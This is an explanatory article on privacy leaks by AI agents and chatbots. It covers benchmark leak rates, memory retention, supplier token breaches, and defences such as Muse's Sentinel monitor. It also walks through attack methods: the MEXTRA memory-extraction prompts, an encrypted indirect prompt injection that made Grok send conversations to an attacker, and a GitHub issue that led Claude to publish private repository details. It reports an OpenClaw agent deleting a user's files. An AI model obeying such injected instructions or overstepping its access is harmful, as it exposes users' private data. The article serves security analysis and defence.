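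The last column shows how much leaks depend on chance. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking on every run of every task, about 86% of tasks would leak at least once in five runs. The actual figure was 46%, so the agent handles many tasks safely every time and leaks repeatedly on others. A user who has seen an agent do a task safely once has some reason for confidence, but the agent can still leak on a later run, such as the fourth month of a monthly report.

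Agents were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive than information that is sensitive only in context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A model can learn to withhold a card number from almost everyone, but to decide whether to share a hotel booking, it has to consider who will read it. The booking is harmless in a message to a travel companion but may be damaging in one to an employer.

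### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

In all the tests so far, the agent's material already contains the private fact. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) study private facts that no tool contains but that the agent infers by combining results. They call this Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk (TOP-R) and give the example of an unannounced pregnancy.

In an invented case of the same kind, a manager asks the company's assistant who should staff a trade fair in November. The assistant looks up one employee in three tools, and each result has a sensitivity score between 0 and 1.

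| Tool | Result | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A private appointment every fourth Tuesday since April | 0.2 |
| Catering orders | Wine at team dinners until March, none since | 0.1 |
| Travel requests | No flights from October onwards | 0.2 |

A colleague could see any one of these and think nothing of it. The assistant sees all three and advises the manager to choose someone else, because she will probably be on maternity leave. Qiao and colleagues count a leak when

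$$\mathrm{Sensitivity}(\{k_s\})-\max_{i\in C}\,\mathrm{Sensitivity}(\{i\})>\delta,$$

where $C$ is the set of results the agent combined, $k_s$ is the conclusion it drew and $\delta$ is a threshold. If the pregnancy has a sensitivity of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the difference is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the answer is a leak. The manager was allowed to make each lookup, and a filter that scanned the results for medical terms would have found none.

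The researchers pair each such case with a benign version that adds one clue. Here, the clue might be a note that the employee is training with a coach for a November marathon, which would explain the appointments, the missing wine and the travel request. An agent that still reports a pregnancy is matching a pattern without weighing the evidence, and it could start a false rumour.

When given clues that pointed to a secret, eight models nearly always inferred it and gave it away, with an average leak rate of 90.24%. The researchers built the scenarios to contain such clues, so the rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary tasks would expose a secret. Qiao and colleagues add that stronger reasoning can increase the risk, because a more capable model is better at putting the clues together.

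### Instructions, checkers and less data

Telling the model to respect privacy is the easiest remedy, but it had opposite effects in two studies. Qiao and colleagues added a "Privacy Enhancement Principle" to the prompt, which reduced the average leak rate to 46.58%. Roh and colleagues told a GPT-4o shopping agent to be careful not to use irrelevant information, and it overshared more.

| Remedy | Leakage before | Leakage after | Effect on performance |
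|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy principle in the prompt (Qiao and colleagues) | 90.24% | 46.58% | Combined score for safety and sound reasoning rose from 0.167 to 0.624 |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant details (Roh and colleagues) | 58.9 disclosures per 100 actions | 86.0 per 100 actions | – |
| Irrelevant details removed beforehand (Roh and colleagues) | – | – | Task success changed by between −3.3 and +17.9 points |

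Roh and colleagues suspect that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore and led it to take more steps. They tested it with only 13 invented shoppers on one website, so the increase may not occur elsewhere. The two studies also tested different behaviour, since Qiao and colleagues wanted the model to withhold a conclusion, while the shopping agent had to keep details out of every search and click. Even the more successful instruction failed to prevent slightly more than half of the leaks, and PrivacyLens had already found substantial leakage despite privacy instructions in the prompt.

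A second model could check each message before it goes out, much as OpenAI's separate check looks for conversation data about to leave ChatGPT. The evidence for this is indirect. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find leaks in the agents' records and report that its judgments agreed closely with people's, but it had a list of the facts to protect and the people who shouldn't receive them. A checker in a real office would have to infer both, and might overlook bookings and preferences as the agent does. A checker that read only text would also have missed most of what GPT-4o explicitly revealed on Amazon. Roh and colleagues propose monitoring actions as well, but leave that for later work.

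Giving the agent less data is more dependable, because it can't repeat a detail it never received. Roh and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet delete irrelevant details from the shopping prompts before the agent saw them, and checked the deletions by hand. With Browser-Use, the average success rate across the six combinations of website and prompt style rose from about 92% to 99%. The largest gain, 17.9 points, was about five tasks, and success fell in one combination, by a single task. The agents also reported their own success, so this is modest evidence that removing data improves performance, but there was little sign that it hurt performance.

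It is hard to know in advance what a task will need. A shopping request is short enough to remove the private details from. In the tasks by Guo and colleagues, however, the private facts are in the same emails and documents as the information the agent has to use, so it couldn't do the job without those documents. The trade-fair assistant might have a good reason for each of its three lookups. Mac's agent needed his bank data, but he could have removed its connection to Slack without affecting the report. Designs such as CaMeL instead restrict where data can go after the agent has read it.

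### Do the tests exaggerate?

In some respects, these tests overstate how much assistants leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues first ran every candidate task with GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only those that made it leak. They also reworded the requests to make disclosure more tempting, for example by asking for a briefing that readers could understand without other documents. Claude Opus 5's leak rate of 32.5% therefore comes from tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and its rate on everyday office work is probably lower. Roh and colleagues count minor details as disclosures, such as a shopper's preference for Bluetooth when the task doesn't require it, as well as sensitive ones such as a divorce.

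Language models also help set the standard for what is private. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 generated the tasks and judged the results. A fact stayed on the protected list only if a model playing three characters, from very protective to unconcerned, judged in every role that sharing it would be wrong. This should remove many doubtful cases, but the three judgments came from one model, so they may be less independent than those of three people. The researchers reduced this risk by checking the lists against privacy laws and having people validate part of the work.

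Other features of the tests make leakage look rarer than it is. Roh and colleagues kept each agent on a single website, but real agents move between sites, and advertising trackers can follow them. *PrivacyFlow* points out that even recent benchmarks with live environments give the agent one task at a time, so they miss what leaks from memory over many tasks.

Most of the tests also check only whether an agent tells a recipient too much. Mac's agent wrote exactly the report he had asked for but sent it to the wrong place. An agent could do well on such tests and still confuse two channels with similar names.

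The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models and remedies than for predicting how often an assistant will embarrass its user. Nor can we estimate that rate from public incidents, because users have no way to notice many of the leaks. Mac found out because a colleague told him, but a shopper whose agent clicks on a filter for divorced women will probably never learn of the leak.

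## Stored memories and chat histories

An assistant can also overshare from its memory. A detail a user mentioned while asking about one problem can appear months later in a message about another.

### What gets written and when it returns

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of long-term memory in consumer chatbots. Persistent memory is a store of facts about the user, while chat history lets the chatbot recall earlier conversations. Users can ask a chatbot to remember something, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of its persistent memories without an explicit request.

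Suppose a user asks in March whether her antidepressant could be making her tired. The software might save "User takes an antidepressant" alongside her home town and her favourite food. In June she asks for help with a job application, and the software puts the whole list into the context window ahead of her request. Earlier systems searched the saved memories for relevant entries, but according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), larger context windows have made it popular to include them all.

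A chatbot's memory might record that a user takes an antidepressant but not that she mentioned it only to get medical advice. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes the usual memory format as a flat list of text, which leaves the model to work out what is relevant. A model writing a persuasive application for her might use the antidepressant to explain an employment gap.

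Memory can also contain guesses about the user. In a small pilot with two invented users, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts and had them update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes, while the smaller GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15. Instructions to keep earlier entries encouraged growth, but the difference between models suggests that some guess much more than others.

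Agents may also keep a log of past tasks. Each record pairs a request with the steps the agent took to fulfil it. When a new request arrives, the software finds the records of the most similar past requests and gives them to the model as worked examples. Unlike a list of saved facts about one user, the log can hold requests from everyone who uses the agent.

### From a health question to a job application

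CIMemories tests whether models use remembered facts only where appropriate. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people and gave each about 147 facts and 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The average task required the model to share about 7 facts and withhold about 84. The researchers didn't score the rest because it was less clear whether the model should share them.

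They counted a fact as leaked if the model revealed it even once where it didn't belong:

$$\text{Violation@}n=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\;\max_{t\in T_a,\;j\le n} R(y_{t,j},a),$$

where $A$ is the set of facts that the model should withhold in at least one task, and $T_a$ is the set of tasks in which it should withhold fact $a$. The model writes $n$ messages for each task, $y_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th of them, and $R$ is 1 if that message reveals the fact and 0 otherwise.

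With one task and one run, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts. With 40 tasks it leaked 9.6%, and when the researchers ran each prompt five times, 25.1% of the facts leaked at least once. The total rose with repeated runs because the model leaked different facts in different runs of the same prompt.

The second column of figures below gives the share of necessary facts that each model passed on.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once in five runs | Necessary facts shared |
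|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out the most necessary information. However, a model can leak much less without leaving out much more. GPT-5 shared almost as many necessary facts as Qwen3 and leaked about a third as many unnecessary ones.

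Some of the leaks by GPT-5 and Qwen3 carried information from one part of a person's life into an unrelated one. A loan officer learned how much weight an applicant had lost, a landlord learned that a tenant's nursing licence was suspended, and a company's benefits coordinator received the case number of a divorce. In other errors, the information was on the right subject but too detailed. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts it needed and leaked 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld.

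Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's leaks, but the model also shared fewer necessary facts. Reasoning before answering helped a Qwen3 model leak less with almost no loss of usefulness. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training cut a small Qwen3 model's leak rate after 48 tasks from about 26% to below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness could make a model volunteer irrelevant private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

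The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also labelled which facts were appropriate. The test probably missed some leaks, because a fact counted only if a message stated it in full. The models also had no tools, so they wrote messages but couldn't send them.

Jarin and colleagues also filled a Gemini account's memory with an invented person's details, then used prompts meant to draw those details into emails it would send. Gemini disclosed the requested detail in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 details reached an outside recipient at least once. These included a home address, a mother's maiden name and a miscarriage. The other four chatbots in the study didn't send emails on their own.

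### Other people's requests in an agent's memory

An agent's log creates a different risk, because one user can try to read what others asked. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called MEXTRA and tests it on two agents running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and RAP shops in a simulated online store. Each had 200 past requests in its memory.

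The researchers recovered 50 requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP, using 30 queries to each agent. A clinician's past request may mention a patient's condition, so an attacker could learn about the patient without opening the health record.

The attack asked the agent specifically for the earlier examples in its context, in a form the agent could deliver. Asking it to repeat the whole context didn't work, because the context is full of instructions and tool descriptions. RAP acts by searching and clicking, so the attackers told it to enter the examples in the shop's search box, claiming to have lost them. Without a suitable output format, the attack recovered only 6 requests from RAP.

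The attackers extracted nearly everything the agents' software retrieved. EHRAgent's software gave the model four old requests per query, but many were repeats, so the 30 queries retrieved only 55 different requests. The attackers got 50 of them. The number they could extract therefore depended heavily on how the software found similar requests. EHRAgent normally used edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. When Wang and colleagues switched it to cosine similarity, the attack recovered 19 to 27 requests, depending on the embedding model.

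The stored requests came from research datasets, and both agents kept all users' records in one memory. Wang and colleagues expect that separating users' records would limit the attack. The result therefore applies to a hospital or company agent with a shared log, but is weak evidence about whether a stranger could read someone's ChatGPT memories. Separation also needs testing, and *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several users, checks private and shared memory stores for information that reached the wrong user. The systems it tested had much more trouble withholding private details that seemed relevant to the task than details that were clearly unrelated.

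### The Grok chat-history leak

On 20 August 2026 the security company Adversa AI disclosed a way for a web page to steal a user's conversation from Grok. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. Grok then sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything the user had typed in that conversation, without requiring a click or showing a warning.

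The attack was an indirect prompt injection with encrypted instructions. The page also supplied what was needed to decrypt them, and Grok did this in the environment where it runs code. Filters that scan a page for suspicious wording don't run code, so they had only scrambled text to check. The decrypted instructions reached Grok as the output of its own program, which it tended to treat as more trustworthy than text from a web page. Grok then put the user's information into a web address and opened that address.

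Paganini (2026), in *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft*, refers to the user's "full chat history", which could suggest every conversation on the account, but Adversa's description covers only the prompts in the current conversation. Those prompts can still reveal a lot, for example if someone has discussed a diagnosis for an hour before pasting in a link. By Adversa's description, opening the link in a new conversation would have kept the attacker from getting the diagnosis.

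Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix, and it didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. Adversa sells protection against such attacks and gave no success rate for this one. xAI had dismissed similar reports in 2024, closing them all as "Informational", according to a post that Willison quotes in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*.

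Conversations have also become public through link sharing that worked as designed. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reviewed Grok transcripts that had appeared in Google's search results. Google had also indexed over 4,500 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link, although a notice had warned that this could happen.

### Poisoned memory

The Grok attack could steal only from a conversation that included the malicious page. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an instruction or a false fact into an assistant's memory, where it can affect later conversations too. For example, text on a web page might cause an assistant to save a note that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. When the user asks for help with an invoice weeks later, the software loads the note, with no obvious sign that it is false. Closing the page, or deleting the email if the attack came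 by email, doesn't remove the note.

CoSnitch planted instructions in Copilot's memory. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), separate research teams published four kinds of attack on agents within about ten days in July 2026, including poisoned memory. An agent with a shared log could also use a planted record as an example when doing other people's tasks.

Ordinary text can make a chatbot store unwanted memories, even without an attacker. Jarin and colleagues pasted notes and emails containing words such as "remember" into chatbots, then asked for routine help with the text. Copilot stored 65.1% of an invented person's 83 details, up from 39.8% in conversations without such words. Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%, and saved email addresses and phone numbers, which it hadn't done without those words. The pasted details were true, but a malicious document could add false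 ones in the same way.

A chatbot could make poisoning harder by showing the user each new entry and its source. Jarin and colleagues recommend a short notice whenever a chatbot stores something and stronger consent for sensitive categories.

### What users can see and delete

The chatbots that Jarin and colleagues studied have memory on by default, but users can turn it off. To test the other controls, the researchers used free accounts to tell the chatbots the 83 details in ordinary conversation in June and July 2026. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memories, and later deleted the memories too.

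| Product | Details still stored after deleting chats | Details visible on the memory page | Direct questions that revealed a detail, chats deleted | Direct questions that revealed a detail, chats and memories deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

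Deleting a chat therefore doesn't reliably delete what the chatbot saved from it. To remove a diagnosis, a user has to delete both the conversation and the saved memory, and may not be able to find the memory. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details in this test, although Copilot's page showed some after the pasted text containing "remember".

Asking the chatbot "What do you remember about me?" isn't a reliable check either. ChatGPT mentioned 31% of the details in reply to general questions like this, but revealed about 71% when the researchers asked about each one separately.

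Deleting everything worked much better for Gemini and Claude than for ChatGPT and Copilot. Some correct answers after deletion could be lucky guesses, since a relationship status has only a few likely values, but guessing can't easily explain why ChatGPT still mentioned ulcerative colitis and the approval of a US work visa. Replika, a companion chatbot also tested, still revealed mental-health details in about 69% of its answers on that subject.

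The Copilot result is harder to interpret. In the accounts that had received pasted text, direct questions revealed a detail only 1.9% of the time after full deletion, compared with 23.8% in the table. The researchers checked after only 48 hours, while OpenAI's limit for deleted chats is 30 days, so some of the remaining information may have disappeared later. The study used only two invented people, and companies change these features often. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during the study.

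## The Drift breach and other failures of access between services

Deleting a chatbot's memories doesn't disconnect it from the user's other accounts. The company that runs the chatbot may still hold access tokens for those accounts, and anyone who steals a token can read the account without going through the chatbot. This happened on a large scale in August 2025, when thieves took tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot talks to visitors on corporate websites. The thieves used the tokens to copy records belonging to Drift's customers, without having to deceive a language model.

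### How an access token works

Suppose a company puts Drift on its website and wants it to pass promising enquiries to Salesforce, a widely used database of customers, sales and support requests. An administrator clicks "Connect Account" in Drift's settings, logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token. The token's scope defines what its holder may do, which could range from only adding new contacts to reading everything the administrator can read.

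An access token usually expires within hours. So that the administrator doesn't have to log in again each time, Salesforce can also issue a refresh token, which Drift exchanges for new access tokens. This can continue for months, until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. After revocation, Drift can't get new access until the administrator consents again.

Most services accept a token from anyone who presents it. A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't stop a thief, because the administrator has already logged in. The token's scope determines what the thief can read, and its lifetime determines how long the thief can use it. A thief could do little harm with a one-hour token that can only add contacts, but could read years of correspondence with a refresh token that covers every support request.

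### From a code account to customers' records

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, intruders had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other software. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

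Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat intelligence team, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders then exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. They searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that they mainly wanted credentials for further break-ins.

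Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company that let website visitors contact it through Drift, published a timeline of its breach. The intruders entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and listed the kinds of data there. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how staff handled support cases and checked how much data they could request at once. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

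The stolen text included customers' email addresses and phone numbers, along with anything they had pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The people who had written to support may never have used Drift or known that it was connected to their correspondence.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report by The Hacker News. The true number of victims is probably between the two, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have disclosed the breach publicly.

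### A slow and partial warning

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect their accounts but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). It also told customers who hadn't linked Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them.

That assurance was wrong. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruders had also used tokens from the Drift Email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. According to Krebs on Security, these included tokens for Slack, Microsoft's cloud service and OpenAI. Customers without a Salesforce link had therefore believed for eight days that they did not need to act.

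The warning also had to pass through several companies. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, six days after its data was stolen, and notified its own affected customers on 2 September.

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, credentials they had created in those services and given to Drift. Those customers had to cancel each key themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, after replacing its credentials. Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigated, finished on 30 September and found no continuing intrusion.

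### Why some customers lost less

Statements from Sophos (2025) and Elastic, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), describe companies that used Drift but were harmed much less than Cloudflare. Sophos also reported on its subsidiary Secureworks.

| Company | Drift's access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Salesforce, including support cases | Intruders copied the text of the cases |
| Elastic | An email account, through Drift Email | One mailbox exposed, Salesforce data unaffected |
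| Sophos | No direct connection to Salesforce | Much lower risk to customer data |
| Secureworks | None after April 2025, when it shut down Drift | No live connection in August |
| Okta | Salesforce, but only from approved network addresses | Salesforce rejected the stolen token |

Much of the difference came from how much data each connection could reach. Drift Email gave the intruders access only to accounts that someone had specifically connected, not to every mailbox in the company. Cloudflare's connection gave access to all of its support cases, although a chatbot that passes on visitors' messages hardly needs to export them all. Cloudflare concluded that outside tools must be "carefully scoped in what they can access".

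A shorter token lifetime would have done less to prevent the final theft, because even ten minutes would have been long enough to copy the cases. But the intruders were active in Cloudflare's account on five days, so without a way to renew their access, they would have had to steal a new token or skip most of their preparation.

Okta blocked the attackers even though the token they tried to use was valid. Drift published the network addresses from which it contacted other services, so Okta had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from those addresses. Okta found the failed attempts in its logs. It says many software suppliers don't offer this kind of restriction.

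Okta also recommends binding each token to the program that requested it. In one method, DPoP, the program signs every request with a private cryptographic key, so a thief can't use the token without the key. This protects customers less well if the thief also copies the key or sends requests from inside the supplier's own systems. Okta sells products that support DPoP, and its experience with Drift is evidence only for the address restriction.

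### Asana: a fault in the connector

Customers' data can also reach the wrong people without being stolen. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their project data through chatbots. The same server handled requests for many organisations and had to keep their data separate. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could have exposed one organisation's information to MCP users in another, according to UpGuard (2025).

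For example, an employee who asked an assistant for overdue tasks might have received some from another company's confidential project. The exposed information could include comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security. There is no indication that anyone exploited it or viewed another organisation's data.

The connector was at fault, because the model would only have passed on what the server returned, and the customers had not given outsiders permission to see their projects. Lyons reported for The Register that Asana has not published the details of the coding error.

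Asana took the server offline and notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after finding the bug. It offered them logs and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. UpGuard notes that the exposure was limited to each MCP user's permissions. Narrower permissions would therefore probably have put less data at risk, but they couldn't have protected the remaining data, because the server controlled the separation between customers. A customer could have avoided the risk entirely only by waiting to connect to the server, which Asana called experimental.

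### GitHub: a valid token and a misled model

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration from May 2025 in which an invented user has one public code repository and several private ones. The user has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub with a token that gives access to all of them. The demonstration involved neither a stolen token nor a coding error in the connector.

Anyone can post an issue, normally a bug report or a suggestion, on a public repository. The researchers posted one containing an indirect prompt injection. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained in it that the project's author wasn't widely recognised and asked for a new section based on the descriptions of all the author's repositories. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, Claude read the private repositories and published details from them in a proposed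 change to the public one. These included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The leak happened because Claude followed a stranger's instructions and its token allowed it to read private repositories while working on a public one. The server worked as designed, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Claude 4 Opus and gave no success rate, so the result shows that the leak was possible but not how often it would happen.

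By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call. A careful user might have noticed that Claude was opening private repositories after being asked to read bug reports. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. The company also sells a product that can limit an agent to one repository per session. With that limit, Claude could have read the malicious issue but could not have opened a private repository afterwards. The limit would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories.

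In August 2025 GitHub began checking MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials. GitHub (2025) presents this as protection against prompt injection. Scanning like this makes credentials harder to steal, but it would probably have let through the details in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a credential.

### Breaches at connected suppliers in 2026

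The closest parallel to Drift in 2026 began at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool for office workers. Malware infected the company around February, and attackers obtained OAuth tokens for its users' Google Workspace accounts, according to Trend Micro. One user worked at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. In a statement quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, Vercel said the attacker took over that employee's Google account and used it to enter some of Vercel's systems.

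At Vercel, the attacker could read environment variables, the settings that a program loads when it starts, which often include passwords and keys. Trend Micro reports that the breach exposed variables from a limited number of customers' projects. The attacker got in through an AI tool used by a single employee, whereas a company's administrator had approved the Drift connection for the business.

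In June 2026 attackers used OAuth tokens from Klue, a market intelligence supplier, to reach its customers' Salesforce data. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, counts at least five security companies among the victims. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, names Huntress and Tanium among them. Tanium had also been a victim of the Drift breach, as Cyber Daily reported in 2025. Replacing the tokens held by one supplier evidently didn't protect Tanium from a breach at another.

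A breach at a supplier can also expose the conversations themselves. Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies, including Notion, a service for notes and documents. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that attackers who broke into Fireworks AI accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be traced to a particular customer. Someone asking Notion's assistant about a private document might not know that another company can receive the conversation.

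Other thieves have been more interested in using the models than in taking data. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who steal AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or using a model at someone else's expense. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, a coding tool, may have exposed AI access keys for 1.4% of its users. These thefts mainly cost the victims money, unless the same keys give access to stored files or conversations.

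### AI risks or ordinary supplier risks?

Drift's language model played no part in the breach. The thieves could have copied the same records through a plain contact form from Salesloft with the same access to Salesforce. From October 2025 attackers used the same method through Gainsight, which sells customer management software, not a chatbot. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) mentions tokens for more than 200 organisations in that case. In *Exploiting Authorization Sprawl Is the New Black*, Uren (2025) expects such breaches to become normal because businesses rent so much of their software from outside suppliers.

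The remedies are also familiar. Okta had required its critical suppliers to support address restrictions since late 2023, whether or not they used AI. The CyberScoop opinion piece *When trust turns toxic* blames the steady accumulation of identities and permissions more than the tokens themselves. A company that treated Drift as an AI risk might have tested the chatbot with hostile questions without checking what data its token could read.

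However, AI gives companies a reason to grant much broader access. An assistant that answers questions about contracts, complaints and past orders has to read them, whereas a contact form only has to add a record. The assistant's supplier may then hold tokens for several services at hundreds of companies, which makes the supplier a valuable target. In August 2025 the law firm Lowenstein (2025) predicted more breaches at vendors that use AI, because so many businesses were connecting to them.

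Companies are also making these connections before the products have matured. Asana's *MCP Server* warned users to expect "bugs, errors, or unexpected results". Atlassian, another maker of workplace software, describes connecting an MCP client to its products as "a customer-elected action" and lists precautions for customers. This leaves much of the responsibility with customers, who can't inspect the supplier's code or see how it stores their tokens.

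The ordinary view is right about Drift, Gainsight and Klue, where AI mattered, if at all, mostly through how much access a supplier held. It doesn't fit the GitHub case, where the token never left the user's own software. An address restriction would not have blocked any requests, and the token would have been revoked only after someone noticed the leak. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, just as a token that couldn't read support cases would have protected Cloudflare's customers.

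## OpenClaw, Muse and Dots: personal agents with standing access to accounts

Drift's customers gave its chatbot access to a few business systems. A personal agent can have access to one person's email, calendar, files and shopping accounts at once, keep that access for months, and use it while the person is asleep. OpenClaw is open-source software that people install and run themselves. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in September 2026, run on computers that their makers control. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI at first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers because the agents need so much computing power. On 2 December, OpenAI extended access to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month.

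| | OpenClaw | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | A machine its user chooses | A separate virtual machine for each user, hosted by Meta | A cloud computer hosted by OpenAI |
| What it can join | Whatever its user connects | Everyday services such as email, and websites it logs in to | Over 4,000 apps, and websites the user signs it in to |
| When it acts unasked | When its user has set it to | Continues a task after the user closes the app | Reads connected apps in search of ways to help |
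| What needs approval | Whatever its user decides | Sending email, purchases and other sensitive actions | By default, new websites; also sign-ins, bookings and payments |
| Who holds the data | The user, and usually the model's provider | Meta | OpenAI |

### OpenClaw's safety depends on its user

People who install OpenClaw have to secure it themselves. Users have left running copies open to the internet, installed malicious add-ons and exposed credentials. Each of these mistakes can do more damage than it would with ordinary software, because the agent already has access to the user's accounts. A stranger who finds an unprotected copy may be able to give it orders. A malicious add-on can use the agent's access, and a stolen credential may keep working long after the user has removed the add-on.

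Even a correctly configured agent can be tricked into disclosing data. In a June 2026 test by Varonis, the company that found SearchLeak, an agent gave up user data in response to phishing, a fraudulent message meant to trick its reader.

Experts make damaging mistakes with these agents too. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and the agent then deleted files from her Mac.

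Even when OpenClaw runs at home, the emails it reads go to the model's provider as part of the context window, unless the user also runs the model locally. OpenClaw works with models from several companies, and the choice of model affects how much the agent tells other people. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, OpenClaw leaked more than twice as often with Kimi K3 as with GPT-6 Astra. A user who switched between them to save money might never learn of the difference.

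### Muse: a second agent at the exit

Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software keeps separate from others on the same hardware. The user's data and connected credentials stay inside it. According to Meta's description, quoted in Gear Live (2026), a second agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine but apart from Muse. Nothing Muse does can reach the internet until Sentinel approves it.

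This puts the main check at the exfiltration channel. Microsoft blocked Copilot's exfiltration routes one at a time, whereas Sentinel should check requests regardless of which feature produced them. It still has to distinguish safe requests from harmful ones, which is difficult because an email to the user's sister and an email to a thief both leave through the same mail service, and a truthful message can disclose more than it should. If Sentinel relies on a language model, hidden instructions might mislead it too. Only outside tests could show how often it blocks the requests it should.

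Meta also lets Muse use passwords and payment details without exposing them to it. For purchases, Stripe's Link service issues a single-use card number, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI's Wallet feature works similarly for Dots. It shows the user the merchant, items and total, asks for a fingerprint or face scan, and pays with a substitute credential, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026).

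These protections work well for card numbers because a shop needs only a valid payment, which a temporary number can provide. A hospital letter has no similar substitute, because the agent has to read it to do anything useful with it. Guo and colleagues found that agents already leaked card details far less often than bookings or personal preferences, so the makers have done most for the data that was easiest to protect.

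### Dots: one approval, then a lasting session

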